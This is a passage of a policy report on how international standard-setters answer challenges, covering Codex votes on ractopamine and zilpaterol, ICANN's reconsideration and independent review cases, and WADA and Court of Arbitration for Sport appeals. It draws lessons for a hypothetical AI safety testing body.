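The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. In October EU agriculture ministers deplored the result and restated that the EU prohibits growth drugs and imports of meat from animals treated with them, as Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports. The EU, China and Russia still ban ractopamine. Although the Codex limits allowed farmers to keep using the drug, some of the largest American pork companies stopped accepting pigs fed with it around 2020 so that they could sell to China.

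### Agreement on the science of zilpaterol

The ractopamine vote may have been a scientific disagreement that better evidence might have resolved. Zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle, is a useful comparison because nearly everyone eventually accepted the science on it.

The EU and others first tried to keep JECFA from assessing zilpaterol. They argued in 2012 that an assessment would waste money because the EU would block consensus whatever the experts found. The EU thus openly admitted that its objection did not depend on the evidence. The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before the risk assessment, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission put zilpaterol on JECFA's list of substances to assess.

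JECFA later recommended limits for cattle liver, kidney and muscle. In 2022 the Commission voted to adopt them at Step 5 but refused to go straight to Step 8, according to the University of Reading (2022). The chair and vice-chairs then consulted about 90 members and heard no new concerns about the science. At the next session the members reconfirmed that JECFA's work was a sound basis for the limits. Thailand also accepted the assessment but worried about people who eat other organs.

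They still could not agree on the standard. USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023) describes two proposed compromises. The United Kingdom suggested a footnote that might let countries record their refusal to accept the limits, and the EU offered to move the limits to Step 8 on the condition that they stay there without being adopted. The United States opposed both, arguing that the footnote would devalue an adopted standard and that holding the limits back would be inconsistent with the science. China and Thailand showed interest in both proposals, but neither won consensus.

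The Commission voted by 86 to 51 to advance the limits and by 88 to 49 to adopt them. These margins were far wider than in 2012, but they don't measure how many governments JECFA persuaded. The EU can cast a vote for each of its member states present, so it could account for more than half of the 49 votes against adoption. Some governments may have voted yes just to end a long argument. *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission* (Jukes, 2023) reports that the chair had noticed "a sense of impatience" among the members.

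The duty to argue from science narrowed the dispute among Codex members. They came to agree about the danger to consumers but still disagreed about other questions, such as whether farmers should use drugs to make healthy animals grow faster. The duty can also give governments a reason to present objections about values as doubts about the data, since Codex takes doubts about data more seriously.

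USDA's description of the 2023 result as a defence of the scientific basis of Codex decisions seems only half right. JECFA could estimate whether a residue would harm people who ate the beef. Whether countries that disliked the practice should have to defend their bans against an international standard was not something an experiment could settle, and the majority of the Commission decided it by vote.

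A country that rejected the zilpaterol limits could still face a trade complaint based on them. Supporters of the result can point out that nobody forced the opponents to use zilpaterol, and Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) notes that countries need not put the limits into law. But in a 2002 case about the labelling of sardines, the WTO's appeal body found that an international standard could count in a trade dispute even if members had not adopted it by consensus. Alemanno and Capodieci think the same reasoning would probably apply to food safety.

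### Whose comments change the final text

The ractopamine limits for muscle, fat, liver and kidney stayed the same despite years of objections. One case cannot show how often comments change the outcome, so researchers have compared drafts, comments and final rules across many cases. The best-known such study covers American government agencies, which must consider comments and answer the important ones.

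In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They coded what each commenter wanted, such as more or less regulation, and checked whether the final rule moved in that direction. Agencies tended to change rules as business commenters wanted, but not in response to other organised groups. A duty to answer comments can therefore change decisions while mostly helping those who already have influence.

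Businesses often know what a rule will cost and can pay someone to write a detailed comment, so some of the difference may reflect better information. The study also cannot rule out that businesses and officials had reached an understanding before the comment period and that the comments only recorded it. Influence over a draft before its publication produces no later change to measure. Young's *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) found more mixed results for bank lobbying over Basel II, where access to the regulators did not reliably bring success.

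American agencies also differ from the four global bodies in that a court can cancel an agency's rule if the agency ignores a serious objection. An official who reads a hospital's comment therefore has to consider that a judge may read it later.

SAFA could make such research much easier by publishing each draft and comment in searchable form, with a note explaining each important change.

### When the evidence is secret or dangerous

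Food regulators already have to explain decisions without publishing all their evidence. Most of the evaluations in FAO's volume on veterinary drugs rely on companies' unpublished data. JECFA instead publishes detailed summaries that include the doses, the number of animals and the effects. Readers can see that the beagles were much more sensitive than the monkeys and ask why JECFA chose the human study, but they cannot check the original records for mistakes.

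Frontier AI adds another problem because the evidence can be dangerous. A full account of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI tester would soon hold such information. The tester would also be an attractive target for spies because it would have early access to every leading developer's models.

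AI testing is also less settled than toxicology. JECFA and EFSA disagreed about one small study, but they shared the ideas of a no-effect dose and a safety factor. AI testers have no equally established method. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that benchmarks become too easy as models improve, that test results often come without a stated margin of uncertainty, and that a certificate can become outdated when a developer changes the model. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions. An honest explanation of the result would have to state how thoroughly the testers searched and how uncertain their conclusion is.

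The Council on Foreign Relations proposes that separate organisations define what "safe" means, maintain the testing equipment and carry out the evaluations. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the definitions. This separation resembles the one at Codex and would make it harder for a developer to influence both the test and the pass mark. But judging by the zilpaterol dispute, people could accept a test result and still disagree about whether the risk was worth taking, and someone would have to decide that openly.

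Publishing **redacted reasons** is the simplest way to handle dangerous evidence. SAFA could publish the type of danger, the pass mark, the result and any disagreement among its experts, but withhold the instructions that produced a dangerous answer. Outsiders could then challenge the reasoning but not check whether the hidden part supports it. SAFA and the developer would also be tempted to hide embarrassing facts along with dangerous ones. An outside reviewer with the full text could check each deletion, but SAFA would have to agree to let the reviewer overrule it.

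Cleared reviewers could see everything, so they might notice that the testers had given up too soon or that a dangerous result was missing from the summary. The public would have to trust their conclusion without seeing the reasons for it, so it would matter a great deal who chose them. If the US government granted the clearances, it might exclude experts from most of the countries where people use the models. The Council on Foreign Relations says that outside testers currently get access at a company's discretion, for one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Testers who want to be invited back therefore have a reason not to be too critical.

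**Delayed publication** already works fairly well for software flaws. A researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes the details. SAFA could do the same with a weakness in a model's safeguards, and it could publish old test questions after replacing them. But outsiders would see the reasons too late to affect the decision. By then millions of people may be using the model, and if the developer has let people download it, nobody can recall every copy. A long delay can also damage trust in the body, as WADA found when the positive tests of 23 Chinese swimmers became public only after three years. Some information never becomes safe to publish. Unlike a software flaw, which a company can repair within weeks, instructions for making a dangerous virus may be just as useful to an attacker ten years later.

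## Challenging the body's own decisions: ICANN's independent review

When ICANN removed the limit on .org prices in 2019, the charities that had objected could do little about it. But the registrar Namecheap took ICANN to a panel of outside arbitrators, which ruled in 2022 that ICANN had broken its own bylaws. Few private standard-setters let outsiders challenge them this way. Even so, winning does not always get the claimant what it wanted. Another company won a case about the domain ending .web in 2021, but the ending went to its rival five years later, as Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* reports.

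### Asking ICANN to think again

The cheapest step is a complaint to ICANN's ombuds office, which looks into unfair treatment and can suggest a solution but cannot overturn a decision. A June 2026 paper for the Board describes the ombuds as an "independent, impartial and neutral voice" (ICANN, 2026). The Board appoints the ombuds but needs a three-quarters vote to dismiss them.

The next step is a Reconsideration Request, which usually has to arrive within 30 days of the decision. The person or organisation filing it must show that the decision harmed them and argue that the Board or staff broke ICANN's policies or commitments, overlooked important information, or relied on false information. Under ICANN's bylaws, the ombuds normally gives an opinion within 15 days. A Board committee then answers each argument and recommends a decision, and the requester can send a rebuttal of up to ten pages.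 The full Board should decide within 135 days of the request.

ICANN bears the normal costs, so the procedure is fairly quick and cheap. Its weakness is that the Board makes the final decision about its own conduct. Three applicants for the .hotel domain called the procedure a "sham" in a lawsuit. They complained that the Board merely repeated positions drafted by ICANN's lawyers, according to Murphy (2024), in *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges*. Members of the GNSO council made a similar complaint in 2024. By then people had filed dozens of requests, and ICANN had dismissed almost all of them.

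A recent dispute suggests that a request for reconsideration can help even without a ruling. Verisign runs the .name domain and wanted to cancel about 22,000 old registrations of the form firstname.lastname.name. ICANN approved the plan after checking only its effects on security, stability and competition, according to Domain Brief's *Was eine Registrierung wert ist, wenn die Registry aufhört*. In September 2026 Patrik Fältström, a former chair of ICANN's security committee, asked ICANN to reconsider. He warned that whoever bought lastname.name next could receive the previous user's email, including messages about passwords.

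ICANN grouped six such requests together in October. In November Verisign agreed to keep the existing registrations as long as at least one registrar still offered them, and ICANN declared its approval void. Domain Brief's *Verisign will bestehende .name-Registrierungen auf der dritten Ebene doch weiter betreuen* reports that the Board had still not ruled on the requests. The requests probably contributed to the retreat, but it may have helped that one complainant was a well-known security expert.

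### How an independent review works

Someone who wants a ruling from outside ICANN can request an Independent Review Process (IRP). Any person, company or group can file a claim if an act or omission by ICANN's Board or staff has directly and materially harmed them. The claimant must show that ICANN violated its articles of incorporation or bylaws, not just that it made an unwise decision.

ICANN promises in its bylaws to apply documented policies "consistently, neutrally, objectively, and fairly". A company would have a good claim if it lost a domain ending because ICANN applied a secret rule, but probably not if the rule was published but foolish.

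Three arbitrators hear each case, and the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, which is independent of ICANN, administers it. The arbitrators decide for themselves whether ICANN broke its rules, but they may not replace a reasonable business judgement by the Board with their own. They can declare a violation, recommend that ICANN suspend or correct a decision, and divide the costs. According to BTW Media's *IRP awards and the cost of making ICANN listen*, the arbitrators often cannot award a domain ending or cancel a contract with another company.

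Independent review does not cover some subjects, including country domain endings, internet addresses and ICANN's grants to good causes. In 2024 ICANN proposed a bylaw change that would also have let it exclude future programmes from review. Nearly every community group opposed the change, which needed the Empowered Community's approval. One director told the GNSO council that it was "not going to pass", and ICANN cut the proposal back to the grants alone, so the community's veto protected the review procedure without being used.

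For many claimants this review may be the only hearing they can get. Companies that applied for new domain endings in 2012 had to promise not to sue ICANN, although Murphy notes that courts have disagreed about whether that promise is fully enforceable. SAFA could ask for a similar promise from developers who want it to test their models.

ICANN pays the arbitrators, and each side normally pays its own lawyers. In Namecheap's case the panel and administration cost about $856,000, not counting either side's lawyers. In the .web case ICANN had to repay $450,000 in legal fees for a request for emergency relief alone. A claimant may also have to pay ICANN's legal fees if the panel finds the claimant's conduct frivolous or abusive.

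A panel is supposed to decide within six months of its formation, but the best-known cases took much longer. The table shows the time from filing to the main ruling. All five rulings were at least partly in the claimant's favor.

| Dispute | Filed | Main ruling | Months | Result for the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | June 2008 | February 2010 | 20 | Got the ending |
| .africa | October 2013 | July 2015 | 21 | A rival got the ending |
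| .amazon | March 2016 | July 2017 | 16 | Got the ending |
| .web | November 2018 | May 2021 | 30 | A rival got the ending |
| .org and .info prices | February 2020 | December 2022 | 34 | No return of price limits |

The median is 21 months. These are famous cases, so they don't show how often claimants win or how long a typical case takes. Murphy counted more than 20 filings in the 16 years to September 2024 and wrote that ICANN's ratio of wins to losses was "not great". ICANN publishes the documents from many cases, but BTW Media points out that these do not amount to a scorecard, and that nobody knows how many people considered a claim and gave up.

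### The 2016 reform and the missing judges

Before 2016, panels could review only the Board's conduct. Under the rules, they had to concentrate on whether the directors had avoided conflicts of interest, informed themselves with reasonable care and used independent judgement. This made it easier for ICANN to defend a decision that directors had taken carefully but that broke one of its other promises. It was also unclear whether ICANN had to obey a ruling, and the .xxx panel regarded its own ruling as advice.

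The 2016 bylaws extended the review to ICANN's staff and required panels to judge objectively whether ICANN had complied with its articles and bylaws. They also made rulings binding as far as the law allows, and a winning claimant can ask a court to enforce them. The community received these powers, among others, when the US government gave up its supervision of ICANN.

However, ICANN was very slow to appoint the judges. Since April 2013, its bylaws had called for a standing panel, a permanent group of trained arbitrators from which three would be chosen for each case. Until the panel existed, the two sides had to find arbitrators for each new case, which took time and made rulings less consistent. The .hotel applicants sued over the delay in 2020 and claimed that ICANN had saved $2.7 million in fees by not appointing anyone.

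The Board approved a panel in January 2024 and named its 12 members that September, more than eleven years after the promise. One member is from Africa and the other 11 are from North America or Europe, although most internet users live outside those two regions.

Seven community volunteers chose the candidates and at first reviewed their applications without seeing their names. Their chair worked for Verisign, which was then trying to secure .web. Nothing suggests that he misused the role, but a company with so much at stake in ICANN's decisions should not have had an employee leading the search for the people who would review them. It was also awkward to have Jones Day, the law firm that defends ICANN in these cases, write the legal text of new procedural rules.

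### Two companies that got their domain endings

ICM Registry applied in 2004 to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN's Board agreed in June 2005 to negotiate a contract. In August the head of NTIA, the US agency that then had to authorise changes to the root zone, wrote to ICANN that nearly 6,000 people had sent his department objections. He asked for more time to consider them. Other governments also had concerns, so it is hard to tell how much the American letter mattered. But ICANN knew that the US government could keep .xxx out of the root. The Board rejected the application in 2007.

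In 2010 a majority of the panel ruled for ICM. It found that the Board had accepted in 2005 that ICM met the requirement for support from a defined community, and that reopening the question was inconsistent with applying documented policy neutrally and fairly. The next month, ICANN published a paper setting out its options. The Board could have rejected the ruling, but in 2011 it approved .xxx against governments' advice. The panel's opinion gave directors a reason to make that politically difficult decision.

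Amazon's case was also about governments. The company applied for .amazon, and Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region and a river that they share with other countries. The governments' committee advised ICANN to refuse, and the Board did. In 2017 a majority of the panel found that the Board had treated the advice as conclusive when it should have made an independent judgement. ICANN had to reimburse Amazon $163,045.51 and reconsider the applications.

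The panel had not decided that Amazon deserved the name or that the governments' concerns were unfounded. The Board encouraged the two sides to negotiate, but their talks did not produce an agreement. It then let the company go ahead despite the governments' advice. Amazon promised to reserve some names for the countries of the region, and .amazon entered the root zone in 2020, three years after the ruling.

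### .africa and .web

DotConnectAfrica, a non-profit trust from Mauritius, also faced opposition from governments. The African Union supported a rival applicant for .africa, and the governments' committee advised ICANN to reject DotConnectAfrica's application. The panel found in 2015 that the Board had acted inconsistently with ICANN's articles and bylaws. Within days, the Board accepted the findings and let evaluators resume work on the application. ICANN also repaid DotConnectAfrica's share of the costs, $198,046.04.

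DotConnectAfrica still needed the support of enough African governments, and the evaluators found that it lacked it. ICANN gave .africa to the rival in 2017. DotConnectAfrica sued in California and lost, because it had told the arbitrators that it had given up its right to sue, which persuaded them to treat their ruling as binding. Its founder, Sophia Bekele, argues in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* that applicants can win rulings and "still walk away" with nothing. She has an obvious interest in the argument, but the .web dispute supports it.

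Nu Dot Co won ICANN's 2016 auction for .web with a bid of $135 million. Verisign, which runs .com, had secretly provided the money. The runner-up, Afilias, complained that this broke the rules for applicants. ICANN's Board discussed the complaint that November without keeping a record. It decided not to address the question while the dispute continued, and did not tell Afilias about this decision.

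The panel unanimously found that ICANN had violated its duties of fairness and transparency. Afilias wanted the panel to disqualify Nu Dot Co, but the panel said that the Board had to make that decision first. Domain Incite reports that the panel told ICANN not to sign a contract for .web until the Board had decided whether the deal with Verisign complied with the rules. ICANN had to repay $479,458.27 in review costs on top of the fees for emergency relief. When Afilias then asked for an additional decision, the panel found the request frivolous and ordered Afilias to pay ICANN $236,884.39.

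In 2023, the Board found in favour of Verisign, 16 months after the ruling became final. Altanovo, the company that now owned Afilias's application, filed a second case that July. Altanovo (2023) pointed out that Verisign was ICANN's largest source of revenue. This shows why somebody other than the Board should have decided whether Verisign's conduct was acceptable, although it does not prove that the Board was biased.

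No panel ever ruled on the second case. The arbitrators held a hearing in November 2025, and the case was still open in June 2026. On 22 July Verisign announced that .web had entered the root zone and that the companies had resolved all their disputes on confidential terms (Verisign 2026). According to Domain Incite, Verisign probably paid Altanovo to withdraw. If so, the threat of a ruling may have been worth a great deal to Altanovo, but the public never learned whether an independent panel would have upheld the Board's decision.

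The public also had an interest in the result, because people had long seen .web as a possible competitor to .com. The same company now runs both, and .web has no price cap.

### Namecheap and the price limits

Namecheap first had to show that it had a right to complain. The panel held that a general interest in ICANN obeying its bylaws was not enough, but Namecheap had a concrete interest because it sold .org and .info names and paid fees to the registries that ran them. It did not have to prove that a proper procedure would have kept the price limits. That would have been impossible, because nobody can know what the Board would have decided if it had met.

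On the main question, the panel found that ICANN had not acted as openly as its bylaws required. It also found that the staff had decided to remove the limits, which was a policy choice for the Board. Those 3,000 comments had therefore gone to people who lacked the authority to decide. The panel made seven recommendations, including that ICANN hire an economist, decide whether to restore the limits and, if so, approach the registries. But it said it had no power to cancel the ten-year contracts ICANN had already signed.

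Namecheap thought ICANN was moving too slowly and sued it in Los Angeles in early 2024. ICANN argued that it had no duty to act on a panel's "recommendations". In November 2024 its Board considered the economist's work and the comments from 2019 and decided against restoring the limits. The court confirmed the panel's findings in February 2025, but in July it refused to order ICANN to negotiate with the registries. It reasoned that ICANN had considered the recommendations, so there was "nothing for this Court to enforce". Namecheap dropped a second independent review in November 2025.

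The ruling's finding that ICANN had broken its rules was binding, but the part that might have lowered prices was only advice. The 2016 reform did not help Namecheap with that part.

The economic damage has so far been smaller than the critics feared. The non-profit registry that runs .org has not raised its prices since 2019. The company that runs .info raised its price from $10.84 to $19, about 75%, but the old limit allowed increases of 10% a year, and six of those would have taken the price to about $19.20. The old limit would therefore have made little difference to .info customers so far, though they have lost its protection against a much larger increase in future.

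### When a win changes the outcome

Only the .xxx and .amazon claimants got what they wanted, and both had filed under the older rules, when a ruling had less legal force. Five cases are too few to show that the reform made no difference. A more likely explanation is that ICM and Amazon were the only applicants for their domain endings, so ICANN could reverse its decisions without taking anything away from another company. In the other three disputes, a rival applicant or a registry with a signed contract stood to lose. Arbitrators are understandably reluctant to take away the rights of a company that isn't a party to the case, but this means ICANN's decisions are hardest to undo when they favour a company with a strong interest in defending them.

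Delay makes this worse, because the favoured company can sign contracts and find customers while the panel is working. An emergency order can prevent that. The .hotel applicants paid $18,000 for an emergency arbitrator when they feared ICANN was about to give the domain to a rival.

Four of the five claimants were companies with money at stake. The fifth, DotConnectAfrica, was a non-profit that stood to gain a domain ending. A charity with a .org name could have argued that the price decision harmed it, but spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to avoid a slightly higher annual fee would have made no financial sense. Even the trademark owners' group at ICANN struggled when it challenged the handling of the grant programme in 2023. It asked other groups to join its Reconsideration Request and found that "no one had the finances to do it".

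The bylaws try to solve this problem by letting the Empowered Community bring a case at ICANN's expense. As of May 2024 it had never done so. It would first need broad agreement among its groups, and the failed petitions over accountability reviews showed that they find it hard to agree within the deadlines.

Small companies can also lose for reasons unrelated to ICANN's conduct. GCCIX, a Bahraini company that apparently had one employee, filed a claim in 2021 over the rejection of its application for .gcc. Murphy (2025) reports in *ICANN wins IRP because complainant literally doesn’t exist* that the panel dismissed the case in February 2025 because the company had lost its legal capacity in 2018. GCCIX (2025) disputed this and said that a change in Bahrain's rules would have allowed it to revive the company. The review ran for more than three years before the panel settled whether GCCIX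 could bring the claim.

The rulings may still improve later decisions. After Namecheap's case, the Board asked for clearer procedures on who makes decisions and how ICANN handles public comments. Those procedures could help people who would never bring a case.

Independent reviews arising from the new round of domain endings will show whether the standing panel can work faster than its predecessors. Applications closed on 12 August 2026, according to Nameshield's *Get ready for .web*. In an early dispute over .easy, easyGroup demanded that an applicant withdraw, and the Link Freedom Group went to court, according to a September headline from Domain Brief. That dispute is between companies, and independent reviews usually come later, after ICANN has rejected someone.

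### A claim against an AI standard

Suppose SAFA had a similar procedure, and a small developer's model failed its hacking test. The developer then learned that the testers had let one of SAFA's founders repeat the test after a software fault but had refused its own request to do so. If SAFA's founding documents promised equal treatment, the developer would have a claim much like those against ICANN. It could point to a specific promise and a direct loss, and it might have investors willing to pay its lawyers. The arbitrators would need the records of both tests, including any dangerous material, and could tell SAFA to run the test again.

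They would have to be much quicker than ICANN's panels. If SAFA's tests changed every three months, a 21-month case would span seven versions of the test. By the time it ended, the developer would probably have replaced the model.

An emergency order would also be riskier than at ICANN. When an arbitrator stops ICANN from assigning a domain ending, the worst result is usually a delay for a company. An order that let a developer release a model despite a failed test could expose the public to the danger the test was meant to prevent. If people could download the model, a later ruling for SAFA could not undo the release. A safer emergency order would require a quick retest by different testers and keep the model unreleased in the meantime.

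A member of the public who thought SAFA had passed a dangerous model would have a much harder case. The hospital that warned SAFA about its old computers and received no answer, for example, wants to stop the release before an attack happens, so it cannot yet point to any damage. When the trademark owners' group asked ICANN to reconsider its plans for the grant programme, the Board's committee rejected the request because the group was only "speculating" about future harm. Most objections to an AI safety test are about future harm, so the same rule would exclude nearly everyone except developers.

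The hospital has a better argument under the Namecheap ruling. It took part in the consultation, it has computers that an attacker could damage, and SAFA ignored its comment. A panel that followed Namecheap would not require it to prove that a proper answer would have changed the test. But the argument would work only if SAFA had promised in its rules to answer serious comments, since a panel can enforce only the promises the body has made.

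Even then, the hospital might win only a new decision. SAFA could study the old computers, explain why it still considered the risk acceptable and pass the model again, just as ICANN reconsidered the price limits and kept its original decision. That might be reasonable if SAFA decided before the release. If the decision took three years, the hospital would have paid its lawyers to get an answer about a model that hardly anyone still used.

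## Arbitration between the body and those it sanctions: WADA and the Court of Arbitration for Sport

Anti-doping cases usually start when sports authorities accuse an athlete of breaking the rules, whereas ICANN cases start when a company brings a complaint against ICANN. International anti-doping cases end up before the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland. Athletes who refuse CAS arbitration cannot compete, so public courts have had to decide how far to trust it.

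### One player's case, from the test to the Swiss court

In November 2022 Mario Vušković, a Croatian footballer at the German club Hamburg, tested positive for artificial EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells so the blood can carry more oxygen. Sportlegis' *Key Judgments in Sports Arbitration Rendered by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (2025) describes how his case ended more than two years later.

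An athlete's sample goes into two bottles, A and B. Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's Code, a positive A sample is enough to prove a violation if the athlete gives up the right to have the B sample tested. Otherwise the B sample usually has to confirm the result. Under this rule, which lawyers call strict liability, the sports body does not have to show that the athlete meant to cheat, was careless or knew about the drug. A runner who swallows a contaminated vitamin pill has broken the rules, although her lack of fault can shorten her ban. The rule is harsh, but without it most cases would depend on what an athlete knew, which a sports body has few ways of finding out.

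The sports body must prove the violation to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", which requires more than showing that doping was more likely than not, but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A confirmed laboratory result is sufficient proof, so athletes who deny doping often have to challenge the laboratory's work.

The German Football Association's sports court heard the case first and banned Vušković for two years. He appealed to CAS. WADA and Germany's anti-doping agency also appealed, seeking a longer ban. CAS does not defer to the first panel, and either side may bring new evidence. In August 2024, CAS doubled the ban to four years.

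Vušković then asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to annul the award. Swiss law allows this on only five grounds, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018):

- the appointment of the arbitrators was unlawful;
- they wrongly accepted or refused jurisdiction;
- they went beyond the claims before them or left one undecided;
- they treated the parties unequally or failed to hear one of them;
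- the award is incompatible with Swiss public policy.

The list does not include ordinary mistakes about the facts. Vušković argued that the CAS panel had relied on technical images from the EPO test without the expertise to interpret them, and that WADA's rules prevented him from producing evidence in his favour. The court rejected all his arguments in February 2025. It also held that the principle of giving an accused person the benefit of the doubt belongs to criminal law and does not apply to penalties from private sports federations. By then he had missed more than two years of professional football, because a ban normally stays in force during an appeal.

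His complaint about the images would matter in any technical field, because arbitrators who cannot interpret the evidence have to choose which expert to believe. The Swiss judges were no better able to interpret it, and the law did not require them to.

An award violates public policy only if its result, not just its reasoning, conflicts with the most basic principles of Swiss law. According to Sportlegis (2025), the court had found a violation of substantive public policy only once. That 2012 case involved the Brazilian footballer Francelino da Silva Matuzalem, who faced an indefinite ban unless he paid his former club more than 11 million euros. The court intervenes more readily over jurisdiction. In July 2025 it annulled a football award because the player's contract gave employment disputes to the Hungarian courts.

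The Swiss court can also reopen an award because of new evidence, but it rarely does. It did so for the American gymnast Jordan Chiles in January 2026, and her law firm, Homburger, counts this as the sixth such success since 1989.

### WADA's right to appeal against lenient decisions

A national anti-doping agency may be reluctant to ban one of its country's stars. The World Anti-Doping Agency's Code therefore lets it appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) even when the athlete and the national agency both accept a decision. The athlete, the other party to the case, the international federation and the athlete's national agency can also appeal, as can the International Olympic Committee if the decision may affect the Olympic Games.

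Most parties entitled to appeal have 21 days to do so after receiving the decision or the full file. WADA's deadline falls at least 21 days after everyone else's, so it can wait to see whether anyone else appeals. If a national body makes no decision, WADA can set a reasonable deadline and, if the body misses it, appeal as though the body had cleared the athlete. National rules repeat these powers. In New Zealand, for example, the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 13* lets WADA appeal to CAS against decisions of the country's Sports Tribunal.

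WADA used its right of appeal when the international swimming federation only warned the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang after a dispute with testers. CAS banned him for eight years in 2020. The Swiss court then set the award aside for bias because the panel's president had posted tweets insulting Chinese people, and a new panel imposed a ban of four years and three months.

The check works only if WADA chooses to appeal. It did not appeal when China's anti-doping agency cleared the 23 swimmers whose positive tests later became public. Their rivals could not appeal, because the Code does not let athletes appeal on the grounds that they would benefit from someone else's disqualification. This rule stops every losing finalist from starting a case, but it means that the athletes most directly harmed by doping depend on WADA's judgement.

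The 2027 edition of the Code also makes WADA's own decisions harder to challenge. CAS will be able to overturn an appealable WADA decision only if the decision was arbitrary. A laboratory that loses its WADA accreditation, for instance, can appeal to CAS, but apparently it will not win just by persuading the arbitrators that WADA made the wrong choice. CAS owes no such deference to the national agencies that WADA supervises.

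### Gundel and the council that chooses the arbitrators

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) set up the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in 1984. The IOC and its president chose half of the original 60 members, and the IOC paid the running costs and could change the statutes. Elmar Gundel, a German rider penalized for the doping of his horse, asked the Swiss Federal Supreme Court whether CAS was independent enough for its decision to count as an arbitral award.

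In 1993 the court accepted the award in Gundel's case against the equestrian federation. But it questioned CAS's independence from the IOC because of their organisational and financial ties, and said that more separation would be desirable. Gundel lost, but the court's comments led to a major reform the next year. The threat to future awards probably persuaded the IOC more than the criticism did, since CAS would be of little use to it if courts refused to recognise its decisions.

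The reform put a new foundation, the International Council of Arbitration for Sport, in charge of CAS's money, rules and list of arbitrators. For many years, the international federations, the national Olympic committees and the IOC each appointed four of its 20 members. Those 12 chose four more to safeguard athletes' interests, and the 16 chose the last four, who were supposed to be independent. Sports organisations therefore chose all 20 members, directly or through their appointees, including the four meant to protect athletes' interests.

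Each side in an appeal picks one arbitrator from the council's list, and the president of CAS's appeals division appoints the third, who chairs the panel. In 2003 the Swiss court held that the reformed system was independent enough. The list had about 200 names by then, so the court thought the parties had a genuine choice.

### Pechstein, Mutu and consent

Two athletes took the question to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against European states. Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, had received a two-year doping ban in 2009 because of her blood profile. Adrian Mutu, a Romanian footballer, had lost his job at Chelsea after testing positive for cocaine, and CAS had upheld an order that he pay the club about 17.2 million euros for breaching his employment contract.

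The European Court of Human Rights first had to decide whether Mutu and Pechstein had given up their right to a fair hearing by accepting arbitration. It had earlier held that companies could do this. The construction company Eiffage, for example, had agreed to arbitration in a contract with the physics laboratory CERN, but it could have declined the contract and taken other work. Pechstein had to accept CAS arbitration to earn her living as a skater, so the court treated it as compulsory, which meant that CAS had to offer the safeguards of a fair trial. Mutu could have gone to an ordinary court, but he had challenged one of the arbitrators, so he had not clearly given up his right to an impartial panel.

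The judges then split five to two over whether CAS was independent, and the majority found no violation. The majority accepted that sports organisations had real influence over appointments, but found that Pechstein had not shown that the roughly 300 people on the list were individually biased. It also saw no problem with sports bodies paying for CAS, because states pay for the courts that hear cases against them.

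The two dissenting judges thought the structure itself was unacceptable, and their argument seems stronger. An athlete can hardly investigate 300 arbitrators. The athlete in this case complained that her opponents had helped choose the people on the list, which could give them an advantage even if every arbitrator was honest.

Pechstein won unanimously at the European Court of Human Rights on a different point. CAS had refused her request for a public hearing, although experts disagreed about the facts and the ban could ruin her reputation. She had claimed almost four million euros, but the European court awarded her 8,000 because nothing suggested that a public hearing would have changed the result. CAS has since changed its rules so that athletes in disciplinary cases can request a public hearing.

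German courts disagreed about whether Pechstein had freely consented to arbitration. In 2015 a Munich court refused to recognise the CAS award, finding that she had accepted an unbalanced tribunal only because she could not otherwise compete. Germany's highest civil court reversed this decision in 2016, holding that she had consented freely. In 2022 the Constitutional Court overturned the 2016 ruling because CAS had denied her a public hearing.

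### Semenya and the meaning of rigorous review

Caster Semenya's case concerned eligibility, not doping. The South African runner challenged World Athletics rules that required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in certain women's events. CAS upheld the rules but had serious doubts about them, including whether athletes could reliably keep their testosterone below the limit. The Swiss court dismissed her appeal in 2020.

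In July 2025 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to two that this limited review had denied her a fair hearing (*Violation of international athlete's right to a fair hearing*, 2025). The judges said that sports bodies could dictate terms to athletes, impose CAS on them and exercise structural control over sports arbitration, so the only public court that could review the award had to examine it more carefully.

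The European Court of Human Rights' *Semenya v. Switzerland Q&A* (2025) gives three conditions for this "particularly rigorous examination". A sports body must have imposed CAS arbitration on the athlete, the dispute must concern her civil rights, and national law must treat those rights as fundamental. Semenya's case met all three. The Swiss court had seen CAS's doubts about the testosterone limit but had done little to find out whether they undermined the award.

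The Grand Chamber held, by 13 votes to four, that Semenya's discrimination complaint about the testosterone rules fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction, because World Athletics is a Monaco association and Switzerland had played no part in making the rules. It therefore did not decide whether the rules were discriminatory, and its judgment left the CAS award in force. Semenya could have asked the Swiss court to reopen her case, but announced in October 2025 that she would not. World Athletics had replaced the rules the month before.

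Weible, Cerqueira and Viret (2025), in *The Legal Implications of the Semenya Ruling from a Swiss perspective*, point out that the Grand Chamber never explained what a particularly rigorous examination involves. They also find its position on CAS hard to follow. If CAS is a proper tribunal, it is unclear why its awards need extra review. If it isn't, somewhat stricter review by a Swiss court cannot fix the problem, and athletes should be able to take their disputes to ordinary courts from the start. One judge, Kateřina Šimáčková, concluded that CAS was not independent, but the majority left the question open.

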